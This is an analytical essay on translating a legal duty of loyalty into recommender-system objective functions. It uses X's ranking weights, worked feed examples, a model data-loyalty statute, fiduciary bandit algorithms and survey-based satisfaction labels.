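# Translating a Duty of Loyalty into Recommender Objective Functions

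## What a duty of loyalty is and how a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all use recommender systems for their feeds. The system computes a ranking score for each item it considers showing a user and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the screen. Most large platforms base that score mainly on predicted engagement, meaning the actions the user is likely to take on an item, such as clicking, commenting on or watching it.

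A duty of loyalty legally forbids someone entrusted with something from putting their own interests ahead of those of the person who entrusted it. Trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors owe this duty. For about a decade, some American legal scholars have argued that companies that hold people's data and decide what those people see online should owe it too. The ranking score would then be an obvious place to look for a breach, since it determines which items count as good for a particular user. But in practice, a duty to respect the user's "best interests" changes nothing in a feed until someone can say what the phrase means for that score, which is a weighted sum of probabilities.

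### Fiduciaries, loyalty and care

A fiduciary is a person who owes duties of this kind, and a beneficiary is the person to whom they are owed. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) describes the basic case, in which a fiduciary holds something valuable, such as money or property, and manages it for someone else. Examples include a trustee who invests an orphan's inheritance, a lawyer running a client's case, and an adviser choosing a client's investments.

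*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two justifications for imposing special duties rather than leaving the parties to sign a contract. The first is vulnerability. Patients entrust their bodies, and clients their money, to someone who knows far more than they do and could abuse the position. The second is economic. A contract covering everything an adviser should do in every circumstance would cost too much to negotiate, and the client could not monitor whether the adviser followed it. The law therefore supplies broad standards in place of the missing terms, and a court judges the adviser's conduct afterwards. Both justifications fit a social media feed fairly well, because the user does not know how the platform chose a post and could not write terms for every future post.

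Fiduciaries owe two main duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the diligence and knowledge the role calls for. An adviser who recommends a fund without reading its accounts breaches that duty, even if his motives are honest. An adviser who studies the market thoroughly and then recommends the fund that pays her the largest commission has a loyalty problem, which her diligence does not cure.

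The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both duties for investment advisers. Under its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), care requires advice in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives. Loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly enough that the client can give informed consent. The SEC treats "best interest" as covering both duties, although some commenters on its draft disputed where the phrase belonged. The disclosure option would matter a good deal for platforms, which already obtain consent to almost everything through terms of service that hardly anybody reads.

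Neither duty is specific enough to decide many questions on its own, so courts and legislatures spell them out, profession by profession, in narrower rules known as subsidiary duties. One of these, the prudent investor rule, has a mathematical core. It applies to trustees in many US states and goes back to an 1830 case, *Harvard College v. Amory*. At first it required trustees to put regular income before speculative gain. Later drafters rebuilt it around modern portfolio theory, the statistical analysis of risk and return across a whole set of investments. Benthall and Shekman cite it as an expert standard that replaces each beneficiary's particular wishes. The drafters turned "best interests" into something close to a calculation, but they had a settled theory to draw on, and feed ranking has no such theory.

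### Obedience or best interests

There are two models of loyalty, and they can conflict. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary does what the beneficiary asks. A lawyer may advise a client to accept a settlement, but the client decides, even when the decision looks like a mistake. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary may refuse a request that would not serve the beneficiary. A trustee can decline to buy a teenager a motorcycle and keep the money for tuition. Obedience suits people who understand their position and can give clear instructions, while the best-interests model suits people who are vulnerable or whose wishes are unclear.

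Balkin applied this body of law to the internet by treating personal information as the thing entrusted. A doctor or accountant may not use what a client confides against that client, and Balkin argued that some online services should face the same restriction. In a draft article announced the following year, Balkin (2015) gave the reasons: these companies keep their operations secret, they encourage people to trust them, and their users can neither understand nor monitor what happens to their data. A service like Facebook could owe narrower duties than a doctor does, depending on the kind of trust it invites.

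That proposal is mostly about what a company does with information. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, by Richards and Hartzog, matters more for feeds because it would forbid companies not only to process data but also to design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them, and a ranking score is plainly part of a tool's design. Richards and Hartzog prefer a duty to serve people's best interests over a duty to obey their choices, partly because companies can manufacture those choices and partly to spare people the work of managing their own privacy. They also limit the duty to what people have exposed to the company, so a video app would be responsible for what its feed does with a viewer's attention, but not for whether the viewer pays the rent on time.

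The drawback is paternalism. Someone who enjoys political shouting matches may not want a company or a judge to decide that cooking videos are better for him. More broadly, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen question whether fiduciary duties for platforms would work and whether they fit with other law. Tuch defends the approach in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*.

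Even obedience is hard to define on a feed, because the user mostly scrolls and seldom gives an instruction. A feed that ranks by engagement is already obedient if obedience means following what the user does (his revealed preference), but it may be disobedient if obedience means following what he says when asked (his stated preference).

### How a feed gets its order

X has published versions of its ranking code in 2023, 2025 and 2026, which makes its "For You" feed the best-documented case.

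The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for one ranking model to evaluate each time somebody opens the app (*Agentic AI*, 2026), so the system first selects a smaller set of candidates. In the 2025 version of X's code, it gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. To find the others, the version released in May 2026 converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's (X, 2026). Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A legal rule that applied only to scoring would miss posts that never become candidates, because the system never scores them.

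Next, a model predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. X's current model reads the user's past likes, replies and shares, and outputs probabilities for fifteen actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author. Four are signs of displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

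The system then adds the predictions up:

final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that no single account fills the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The highest-scoring posts become the feed after a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

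*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights X published in 2023 gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply at 5.0. Li and Gao distinguish between predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, and setting the weights, which reflects the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. This distinction fits the two fiduciary duties, care and loyalty, reasonably well. A sloppy forecast looks like a failure of care, whereas a question about loyalty will usually concern the weights and why the platform chose them.

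Outsiders cannot always see those choices. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the live 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or configuration value that X had left out of the release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect.

### Three clips and one user

Suppose a platform counts only two actions and uses this score:

score = p(watch) + 4 × p(comment)

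Suppose a recommender has three clips to rank for one user: an outrage clip (A), a cooking lesson (B) and a friend's news (C). Suppose also that we know how likely the user would be to say, if asked afterwards, that each clip was worth the time.

| Clip | p(watch) | p(comment) | Score | Place in feed | p(worth the time) | Place by user's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outrage clip | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 |
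| B, cooking lesson | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C, friend's news | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 |

The feed shows the clips in the order A, C, B, the reverse of how the user would rank them. If the user watches only the top clip, the chance that the time was well spent is 0.30, when it would have been 0.80 with B first.

Lowering the comment weight from 4 to below 2.5 would move the cooking lesson above the friend's news, but the outrage clip would stay on top with any pair of positive weights because it scores highest on both predictions. A comment weight below −5 would reproduce the user's order for these three clips, but it would also bury almost anything that people like to discuss. To do better, the platform needs more information about the user, such as a prediction of the "worth the time" answer.

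Li and Gao found a similar limit when they rebuilt X's 2023 ranker in a simulation. Changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure gap between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. They got better results with a gate that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which they take as signs of thought. The gate would not help this user, since the outrage clip also draws the most comments.

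Whether the platform is disloyal to the user may depend on why the company set the weight at 4, which the table does not show. If the company chose that weight because comments bring people back to see more advertising, and knew that users regretted the result, it put its own interest first. If it honestly took comments as evidence that people valued a post, it made a mistake about its users, which is closer to a failure of care. Under a strict no-conflict rule, which forbids anything that conflicts with the user's best interests, the motive might not matter.

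### What "maximize" can mean

A company that "maximizes engagement" may be doing any of several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of objective. The paper grew out of a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. In the table, an impression is one showing of one item to one user, and a holdout is a random group of users whom the company keeps on an older version to measure the effects of its changes.

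| Level | How the company uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Headline target for the company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | Progress over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout | Change in daily users, impressions, quality |
| Launch test | Experiment of one or two weeks that informs whether to release a feature | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
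| Ranking score | Computed for each user and item | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The score in the three-clip example belongs in the bottom row. Nobody at the company has to care about comments for their own sake. An engineer might have proposed the 4, tried it on a sample of users for two weeks, found that those users viewed more posts, and released it. The team would report its growth against the holdout at the end of the year, and the company would report its daily users to investors.

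A change that succeeds at one level can look like a failure at another. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped in the short term, but retention (whether users keep coming back) rose in the long term. A launch test that measured only clicks would have led YouTube to reject the change.

Engineers also cannot simply derive the right weights from the company's goal. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximize long-term retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but hidden differences between users and sessions bias them.

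The choice of level therefore matters as much to a loyalty rule as the choice of measure. If a court ordered our platform to add a "worth the time" term to its score, but the company kept approving launches by time spent, engineers would have a reason to shrink the term at each release until it no longer reduced time spent. The platform would still comply on paper, but its feed would drift back towards clip A.

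### Why platforms rank by engagement

Feeds rank by engagement partly because every session produces engagement data, whereas a survey question reaches only a small fraction of users and posts. Another reason is that most feeds sell advertising, and more time in the feed means more room for it. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that companies' business models drive their design decisions, but also that companies pursue different kinds of engagement. Ranking by engagement therefore does not necessarily favour outrage. People tend to end intense sessions sooner, so a platform such as YouTube, which aims at time spent watching, leans towards lower-intensity material.

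The main reason, though, is that it succeeds by the platforms' own measures. Instagram and Twitter moved to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Several companies at the workshop had kept some users on chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often, and the gap persisted for months or years.

The publicly available data show the same pattern. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent on a semi-chronological feed was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In similar experiments in 2020, time spent averaged 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's chronological holdout, which began in 2016, had about 38% fewer impressions per day.

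Cunningham and colleagues note three limits of such experiments. The comparison feed was the full commercial product, which ranked posts on many terms besides predicted engagement, so differences between the feeds cannot be attributed entirely to engagement ranking. The "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. The experiments also measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make the posts.

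*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X in which users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, but moving users in the other direction had no comparable effect. One explanation is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, in this case conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence on which accounts a user follows. The paper also includes a simulation in which chronological order lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months.

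A platform can fairly say that users choose to come back, and that they choose its ranked feed more often than the alternative. This is decent evidence that users get something out of the feed, but weaker evidence that it serves their best interests, because a user who returns daily for clip A and regrets it counts the same in these figures as one who returns for clip B.

The chronological feed, which critics of engagement ranking sometimes treat as the honest default, did worse on quality than the ranked feed in two of these comparisons. In the 2020 experiments, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's chronological holdout, the rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher than in the ranked feed. The ranked feeds in both comparisons included quality terms, which probably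 explain much of the difference. A court order to switch ranking off would remove those terms along with the engagement predictions.

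## Turning the legal duty into a formal requirement

To do more than switch ranking off, a court would need a rule it could apply to the ranking score. In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023), Richards, Hartzog and Francis offer the most detailed candidate, a model statute for state lawmakers. They took much of its text from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that got out of committee in 2022 but never passed Congress, and added the broad duty of loyalty the bill lacked.

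### The test in the model statute

The main duty is a no-conflict rule that covers both data processing and design. The company has no duty to make anyone's life better. Richards and colleagues describe this as a duty not to betray, under which companies may act in their own interest as long as this does not harm users.

Under the statute, a conflict exists when a practice "results in a disproportionate allocation of benefits" in the company's favour, relative to the individual and collective risk it poses to users. To apply this test, somebody has to measure the company's benefit, the users' benefit and the users' risk. The statute gives no unit for any of these and no threshold for when the allocation becomes disproportionate.

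The essay also states the threshold inconsistently. It quotes the test with "disproportionate" on one page and "significantly disproportionate" on the next, citing the same section of the statute both times. The statutory text in the appendix uses "disproportionate", so a legislature would presumably copy that wording. Companies would much prefer "significantly disproportionate", which would let them keep a larger share before anyone could call the split disloyal.

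A footnote in the appendix causes a bigger problem. It describes a conflict as a case where the risks to the user are disproportionate to the benefits that flow to the user and the company. Written as inequalities, the two versions look like this:

statutory text: conflict if company's share of benefits > a ceiling that falls as users' risk rises

footnote: conflict if users' risk > k × (users' benefit + company's benefit)

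The falling ceiling is an interpretation, because the text does not specify how risk enters the comparison. Suppose a new ranking feature brings the company 8 units of benefit and users 2, at a risk to users of 4, and that the ceiling at that level of risk is 70% and k is 0.5. The feature fails the statutory test because the company takes 80% of the benefits, but it passes the footnote's test because 4 is less than half of 10. If the company's benefit drops to 4, the feature passes the statutory test because the company's share is about 67%, but it fails the footnote's test because 4 is more than half of 6. Read literally, the footnote lets a company count its own profits as justification for a risk to its users, which the drafters of a law against self-dealing are unlikely to want.

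### Exposure, the ordinary user and consent

The statute limits the duty to what users have exposed to the company, and it defines "exposure" as how vulnerable they have become by trusting the company with their data and online experiences. For an engineer, exposure determines which effects on the user to include in the calculation. A feed has many such effects, because the statute's definition of harm and loss includes emotional distress, manipulation, "attention capture" and the opportunity cost of using the product. The minutes our user spends on the outrage clip and later regrets would count as a loss, even if the clip did no other damage.

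The statute judges a company's conduct by the interests of a "reasonable trusting party", a hypothetical ordinary person, so the company does not have to work out what is best for each user or satisfy every user's peculiar wishes. This makes compliance easier to test, since a company could measure average effects in an experiment. But the standard fits awkwardly with a score that the system computes separately for each user, and a feed could pass on average while serving some people badly. The definition is also somewhat circular, because it describes a person whose choices involve "only a reasonable allocation of risks and benefits", which is what the test is supposed to identify.

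Unlike an investment adviser under the SEC's rules, the company cannot rely on users' consent to justify its practices. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which shoppers cannot agree to buy unsafe food. They distinguish consent from choice, which they want to protect. If a user turns on a "more cooking" setting, the company may act on that choice, but a user's acceptance of terms of service that mention "engagement optimization" does not release the company from its duty.

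### General and specific duties

Hartzog and Richards (2022) proposed in *Legislating Data Loyalty* that lawmakers write a broad duty of loyalty and then add subsidiary duties for the situations where companies have the most opportunity to exploit people. The model statute has five of these subsidiary duties, covering collection, personalization, gatekeeping (who else gets access to users and their data), influencing and mediation (how a platform manages contact between users). They are stricter than the general duty and take priority where they apply. The general duty covers whatever the drafters did not foresee.

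They place few limits on the ranking score. The section on personalization deals only with advertising. The section on influencing forbids unfair, deceptive and abusive design, such as exploiting predictable biases to interfere with a user's decisions. That might cover some ranking choices, but the section seems aimed mainly at menus and buttons.

The section on mediation comes closest. It requires reasonable procedures to prevent foreseeable risks to mental health and addiction-like patterns of use. It also requires controls that let users limit their time, switch off autoplay and opt out of recommendations based on their data. These safeguards must start at "the most protective setting". Taken literally, that would turn personalized ranking off by default. This default might not protect users very well, given how much the share of untrustworthy sources rose in Facebook's chronological feed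 experiment.

That leaves the weights mostly to the general duty. The statute allows the state's attorney general to fill the gap by writing a new subsidiary duty for ranking. In the meantime, companies would have to weigh their benefits against users' risks in a "data loyalty assessment" and publish a summary of it every two years. Users could also sue, and a court could order restitution, making the company hand over what it gained. Richards and colleagues include that remedy because the company's gain is often easier to establish than the user's harm.

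### Three possible rules for an objective function

Suppose that U(f) measures how well a feed f serves the user, and P(f) measures what it earns the company. There are at least three ways to turn loyalty into a rule about f:

- **User-maximizing rule:** choose the feed with the highest U(f).
- **Baseline rule:** choose any feed, including the one with the highest P(f), provided that U(f) ≥ U(baseline).
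- **Exclusion rule:** choose the feed by any score that contains no term serving the company.

The user-maximizing rule is the most demanding. It would put our three clips in the order B, C, A and forbid any advertisement that made the feed even slightly worse. The company would earn whatever the best feed for the user brought in.

Under the baseline rule, the company can pursue profit as long as its feed serves the user at least as well as the baseline requires. If two feeds both meet the baseline, the company may pick the more profitable one, even when the other would serve the user far better. How well the rule protects users therefore depends almost entirely on where the law sets the baseline.

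The exclusion rule restricts which terms can go into the score, without considering the resulting ranking. This has the advantage that an auditor could apply the rule by reading the code. But many terms, including predicted comments, can serve both the user and the platform. If the comment term counts as serving the user, the rule allows it and the outrage clip stays on top.

The model statute is closest to the baseline rule because it lets a company design for its own benefit as long as users are not harmed. Unlike the baseline rule, its test also includes the company's share of the benefits, and it does not specify a baseline.

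### A recommender that leaves no user worse off

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a version of the baseline rule. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, a system must choose repeatedly among options whose value it can learn only by trying them. A recommender has this problem with new items. Somebody has to see an untested clip first, and that person may get a worse feed so that later users can have a better one.

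In their model, users arrive one at a time and each receives one recommendation. Every option has a fixed value, which the system learns once somebody tries it. Without the system, each user would pick the option that looks best in advance, which is the default. The system tries to maximize the total welfare of all users, subject to a constraint for each one:

Σ Pr(option r) × E[value of r | h] ≥ E[value of default | h]

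Here h is everything the system has learned so far. The left side is what the user can expect from the system's recommendation, which may be a lottery over several options. The right side is what the user could expect from the default, given the same knowledge.

Their example has three options, with average values of 15, 10 and 5 before anyone has tried them. The first user gets the first option, which is the default. If it turns out to be worth more than 10, the system can never try anything else, because both alternatives look worse. If it is worth 8, the system may try the second option, which averages 10. It must not recommend the third option alone, but it may choose randomly between the second and third if it picks the second at least 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

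Bahar and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such lotteries in the best order. A bad order can rule out options that the system could otherwise have tried. Once the algorithm finds an option better than the default, it uses the surplus to test others. For example, if the second option is worth 9, the algorithm can send a user to the third with probability one quarter and to the second otherwise, because 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8. After testing all the options it can, it recommends the best one it found to everybody else.

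Their main result is that this algorithm always satisfies the constraint and does almost as well as any other system that does. The remaining gap in average welfare shrinks in proportion to the number of users. They also give a version for users who are free to ignore the recommendation, designed so that following it is always in the user's interest.

The constraint protects each user but can still make users as a group worse off. In the worst case with ten options and values from 0 to 10, a system that explores freely achieves more than six times the average welfare of the best system that satisfies the constraint. In a milder case, where the alternatives' values are uniformly distributed and the default looks only slightly better in advance, the ratio is at most 8/7.

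A lawyer might also object that this constraint falls short of a fiduciary duty. Bahar and colleagues themselves associate the full legal duty with a stricter system, which always gives the current user the option that looks best given what it knows. Such a system learns very little, so they offer their constraint as a compromise and accept that banking or health care might not permit it. A doctor who used a lottery to choose between a better and a worse treatment would struggle to defend it by citing the average outcome. Bahar and colleagues' intermediate version requires every option in the lottery to look at least as good as the default, which would rule out the 60/40 lottery above.

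Two features of the model limit how far it applies to commercial feeds. First, the system's objective is already to maximize users' welfare. If the objective is profit instead, the constraint still protects each user's minimum, but the result about total welfare no longer applies. Second, the constraint depends on what information the system has. A platform that never found out whether people regretted the outrage clip could honestly satisfy the constraint, so a loyalty rule of this kind also needs a duty of care that requires the platform to find out.

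### Which baseline?

Bahar and colleagues use what the user would choose without the system as the baseline. For a feed, that could mean closing the app and doing something else, which is hard to measure. The model statute similarly counts opportunity cost as a loss. A company would argue that people who open the app voluntarily must prefer it to the alternative, but the statute does not let the company treat that decision as conclusive.

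A chronological feed is easier to define and build, but it can be a weak baseline because it may contain more junk and its quality depends on what people happened to post that hour. At the other extreme, the law could set the baseline at the best feed the company knows how to make, which would turn the baseline rule into the user-maximizing rule.

The most practical baseline is probably the same feed without the disputed feature. Companies already run this comparison whenever they test a change, and it addresses what a plaintiff would ask, which is whether the feature made users worse off. But it doesn't test the rest of the feed, so if the outrage clip was on top before the change, it can stay there.

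### A bonus for a paid partner

Suppose the maker of the cooking lesson pays our platform, which adds 0.10 to the score of each of that partner's clips. The cooking lesson rises from 0.58 to 0.68 and passes the friend's news at 0.64, so the order changes from A, C, B to A, B, C. If the user watches the top two clips, the expected number of clips worth the time rises from 0.90 (0.30 + 0.60) to 1.10 (0.30 + 0.80).

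If we swap the user's judgements of B and C, the cooking lesson has a 0.60 chance of being worth the time and the friend's news has a 0.80 chance. The same bonus produces the same order, but the expected number falls from 1.10 to 0.90.

| Rule | User prefers the cooking lesson | User prefers the friend's news |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Bonus forbidden | Bonus forbidden |
| Baseline (same feed without the bonus) | Allowed, user gains 0.20 | Forbidden, user loses 0.20 |
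| User-maximizing | Feed must be B, C, A | Feed must be C, B, A |
| General duty in the model statute | Probably no conflict | Probably a conflict, if the company's gain is out of proportion |

The exclusion rule resembles the sole-interest rule, the strictest form of loyalty in trust law, under which a trustee must act only for the beneficiary and may not profit on the side, even if the beneficiary also gains. The exclusion rule forbids the bonus in both cases because the bonus is unrelated to the clip's quality and the company will easily believe that its paying partners' videos are excellent, though this seems harsh when the user is better off.

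The general duty depends on whether the user is worse off, so the result can vary from clip to clip. Since the platform applies the bonus to everything the partner posts, a sensible test would cover all those clips and the ones they displace. A larger bonus corrupts the score more, but it can sometimes help the user. For example, a bonus above 0.42 would put the cooking lesson above the outrage clip, which would benefit a user who prefers cooking.

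The statute's specific duties complicate this further. Under one provision, "first party advertising", which includes advertising within a company's own app, does not violate the duty of loyalty. If the boosted clip counts as first-party advertising, the platform may not breach the duty even when the clip leaves the user worse off. Under another provision, rearranging the choices on a screen to favour the company's interests over the user's is abusive, and a plaintiff could argue that ordering a feed does this. An unlabelled paid clip might also break the separate rule against deceptive advertising.

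### Six steps for finding the user's interests

The example is easy because the table supplies the user's judgement of each clip. A real platform has to find out that judgement for itself. Benthall and Shekman offer a procedure for designing or auditing a system that owes fiduciary duties. They think following it may be necessary for compliance but is never sufficient, because the law is unsettled. Each step requires a feed's designer to make a decision.

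| Step | What the designer must establish | What remains open on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The system's purpose, and the roles and norms around it | Whether the feed is for entertainment, news or friends |
| Identification | Whom the system must serve | Viewers alone, or also people who post and advertise |
| Assessment | What those people's interests are | Which evidence to use, and how much the future counts |
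| Aggregation | How to combine many people's interests | Who prevails when interests conflict |
| Loyalty | Whether the system is aligned with those interests | Whether to maximize them or only avoid conflicts |
| Care | How prudent the designer must be | What evidence is good enough, and what to assume without it |

Context and identification come before any engineering. If the feed exists to keep people in touch with friends, there is a case for ranking the friend's news first, whatever the user thinks of the cooking lesson. Benthall and Shekman would settle such questions by the law and norms of the setting. This approach helps more with a medical app than with a feed that mixes news, jokes and wedding photos.

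Assessment is the hardest step. A designer can infer interests from behaviour, ask people for their preferences or measure their well-being. Behavioural data is plentiful, but many sets of interests could explain the same clicks, and the problem gets worse when people act against their own interests. Stated preferences shift with the wording of the question. Well-being depends on many things besides the feed. Benthall and Shekman also advise against learning users' interests continuously while the system runs, because this opens the learning process to manipulation. Platforms that constantly retrain on new clicks would find that advice hard to follow.

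The designer must also decide how heavily to discount the future. Suppose an hour of outrage is worth 5 to the user tonight, but the lost sleep takes away 6 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.8, the hour is worth 5 − 0.8 × 6 = 0.2 in total, so it looks worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, the total is −0.4. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might keep the user's own values but apply more patience than the user does, as a financial adviser might when a client is tempted to spend a pension early.

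For aggregation, they draw on trust and corporate law, where a duty of impartiality lets a fiduciary treat beneficiaries unequally as long as the reason is not favouritism or self-interest.

At the loyalty step, Benthall and Shekman start from the same no-conflict rule as the model statute, but they implement it by training the system to maximize an estimate of users' interests. This goes further than the rule requires, since a system can avoid harming people without doing the best it can for them. It is also technically risky, because if the estimate leaves out something users care about, a system that maximizes it can harm them badly. Benthall and Shekman mention a weaker alternative from Aguirre and colleagues, under which an AI system would have to disclose its conflicts of interest clearly to users but not remove them.

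The duty of care then governs how well all of this is done. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule" under which it could be negligent to treat engagement as a sign of users' interests. Care also covers the assumptions built into a model for cases where it has little data, because these affect a new user's rankings more than anything the user has done.

### The objections of Khan and Pozen

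Khan and Pozen agree with Balkin that large platforms cause harms that call for legal intervention, but they doubt that fiduciary duties can address those harms at all. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, called Balkin's proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

Khan and Pozen object that a duty to users would give directors "divided loyalties" and that shareholders would still come first. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, as the Delaware judge Laster restated in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024).

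Tuch replies that this misreads corporate law. The company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Since directors must keep the company within the law, they would have to comply with a statute protecting users even if doing so reduced profits. Financial firms already operate this way. BlackRock, for example, managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020 while its directors owed loyalty to its shareholders. Balkin appears to have conceded more than Tuch would, since Khan and Pozen report from conversations with him that he now assumes lawmakers would have to curtail directors' duties to shareholders.

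Tuch's answer is strongest when loyalty is a constraint. A company can maximize profit while following a baseline rule or an exclusion rule, much as it does while following tax and safety law. The user-maximizing rule would replace the company's objective, so the worry about shareholders has more force there. The model statute only prohibits certain conduct, so this worry mostly doesn't apply to it.

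Khan and Pozen also argue that the platforms' business model conflicts with loyalty. A company that earns its money from users' data and attention has such strong reasons to act against users that they think it may be unable to serve as a fiduciary without "fundamental changes" to its business. Balkin (2020) argues in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that these same facts are the reason for the duty. Companies use people's data to predict and control their behavior and sell others access to them, which leaves users vulnerable and dependent. Tuch adds that the law often imposes fiduciary duties on people because they are tempted to exploit their clients. He accepts that strict duties could cut off some of the platforms' income, but thinks this might be a good result.

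This reply is fair, but Khan and Pozen still have a good point about politics. Companies would fight a rule strict enough to change the weight on comments, because it would threaten their revenue. A rule mild enough to pass might change very little, while giving lawmakers an excuse to drop stronger measures, such as breaking up the platforms, which Khan has examined elsewhere.

The last objection is vagueness. Khan and Pozen find ambiguities throughout Balkin's theory, and other critics say the same of loyalty duties generally. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) answer that specific rules in the five contexts would supply the missing detail, while the general duty stayed flexible. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) add that courts have long adapted fiduciary duties to new circumstances. They cite directors'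 duty of loyalty to their companies as proof that such a duty is workable, and argue that it already covers how companies handle data. However, that duty protects the company and not its users, and they acknowledge that no Delaware court has directly recognized a duty of data loyalty.

These replies are only partly convincing for ranking. The specific rules in the model statute barely apply to the ranking score, so courts would have to decide the hard cases under the general duty, whose central term has no agreed measure. Courts could develop one over time if they had cases to decide. Serwin and colleagues think national privacy legislation is unlikely in the near term, so those cases would probably have to arise under state law.

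## Survey answers as training labels

The simplest way to find out whether a clip served a user is to ask the user. Platforms can do this with an item-level survey, which covers one item the user has just seen. For example, the question might be whether a video was worth the time. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys, so a court that wanted such evidence would often find that the company had some.

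Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To rank everything else, a platform needs a proxy model, which predicts how a user would have answered about an item if asked.

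### From an answer to a ranking score

The platform first picks views at random and asks users a question about them. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey that can follow any video in the feed, including one the user skipped. Random sampling makes even a small number of answers useful, because a small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments. Kuaishou samples less evenly because its questionnaire appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half the video, so someone who swipes past an outrage clip after two seconds is never asked about it.

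The platform then has to correct for the people who don't answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found in a large survey dataset at Google that satisfied users were more likely to respond, so raw answers overstate satisfaction. The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, in which a second model estimates each user's chance of answering and the platform weights each answer by the inverse of that chance.

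Suppose our platform surveys 1,000 regular users and 1,000 occasional ones. Of the regular users, 100 answer, and 80 of them say the video was worth their time. Only 20 of the occasional users answer, and 8 of them say yes. The raw figure is 88 out of 120, or 73%. After weighting, each regular user's answer counts for 10 people and each occasional user's for 50, which gives 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

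TikTok uses this method. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) report in *USM* that it helped most with people who rarely respond. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The satisfaction model's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855 for the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer. This check relies on the reluctant users who did answer, though, and weighting cannot recover the views of people who have deleted the app. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people answer at random.

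Next, the platform turns the answers into yes/no labels. Bakhshi and colleagues used a five-point scale, counted the top two answers as yes and the bottom two as no, and dropped the middle one because including it made the model less accurate. TikTok's satisfaction survey has three answers, and its model learns to separate "I don't like it" from the other two. Meta's training data therefore excludes indifferent users, while TikTok's groups them with satisfied ones. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but for a duty that forbids harm, it matters whether a feed full of forgettable videos counts as a success.

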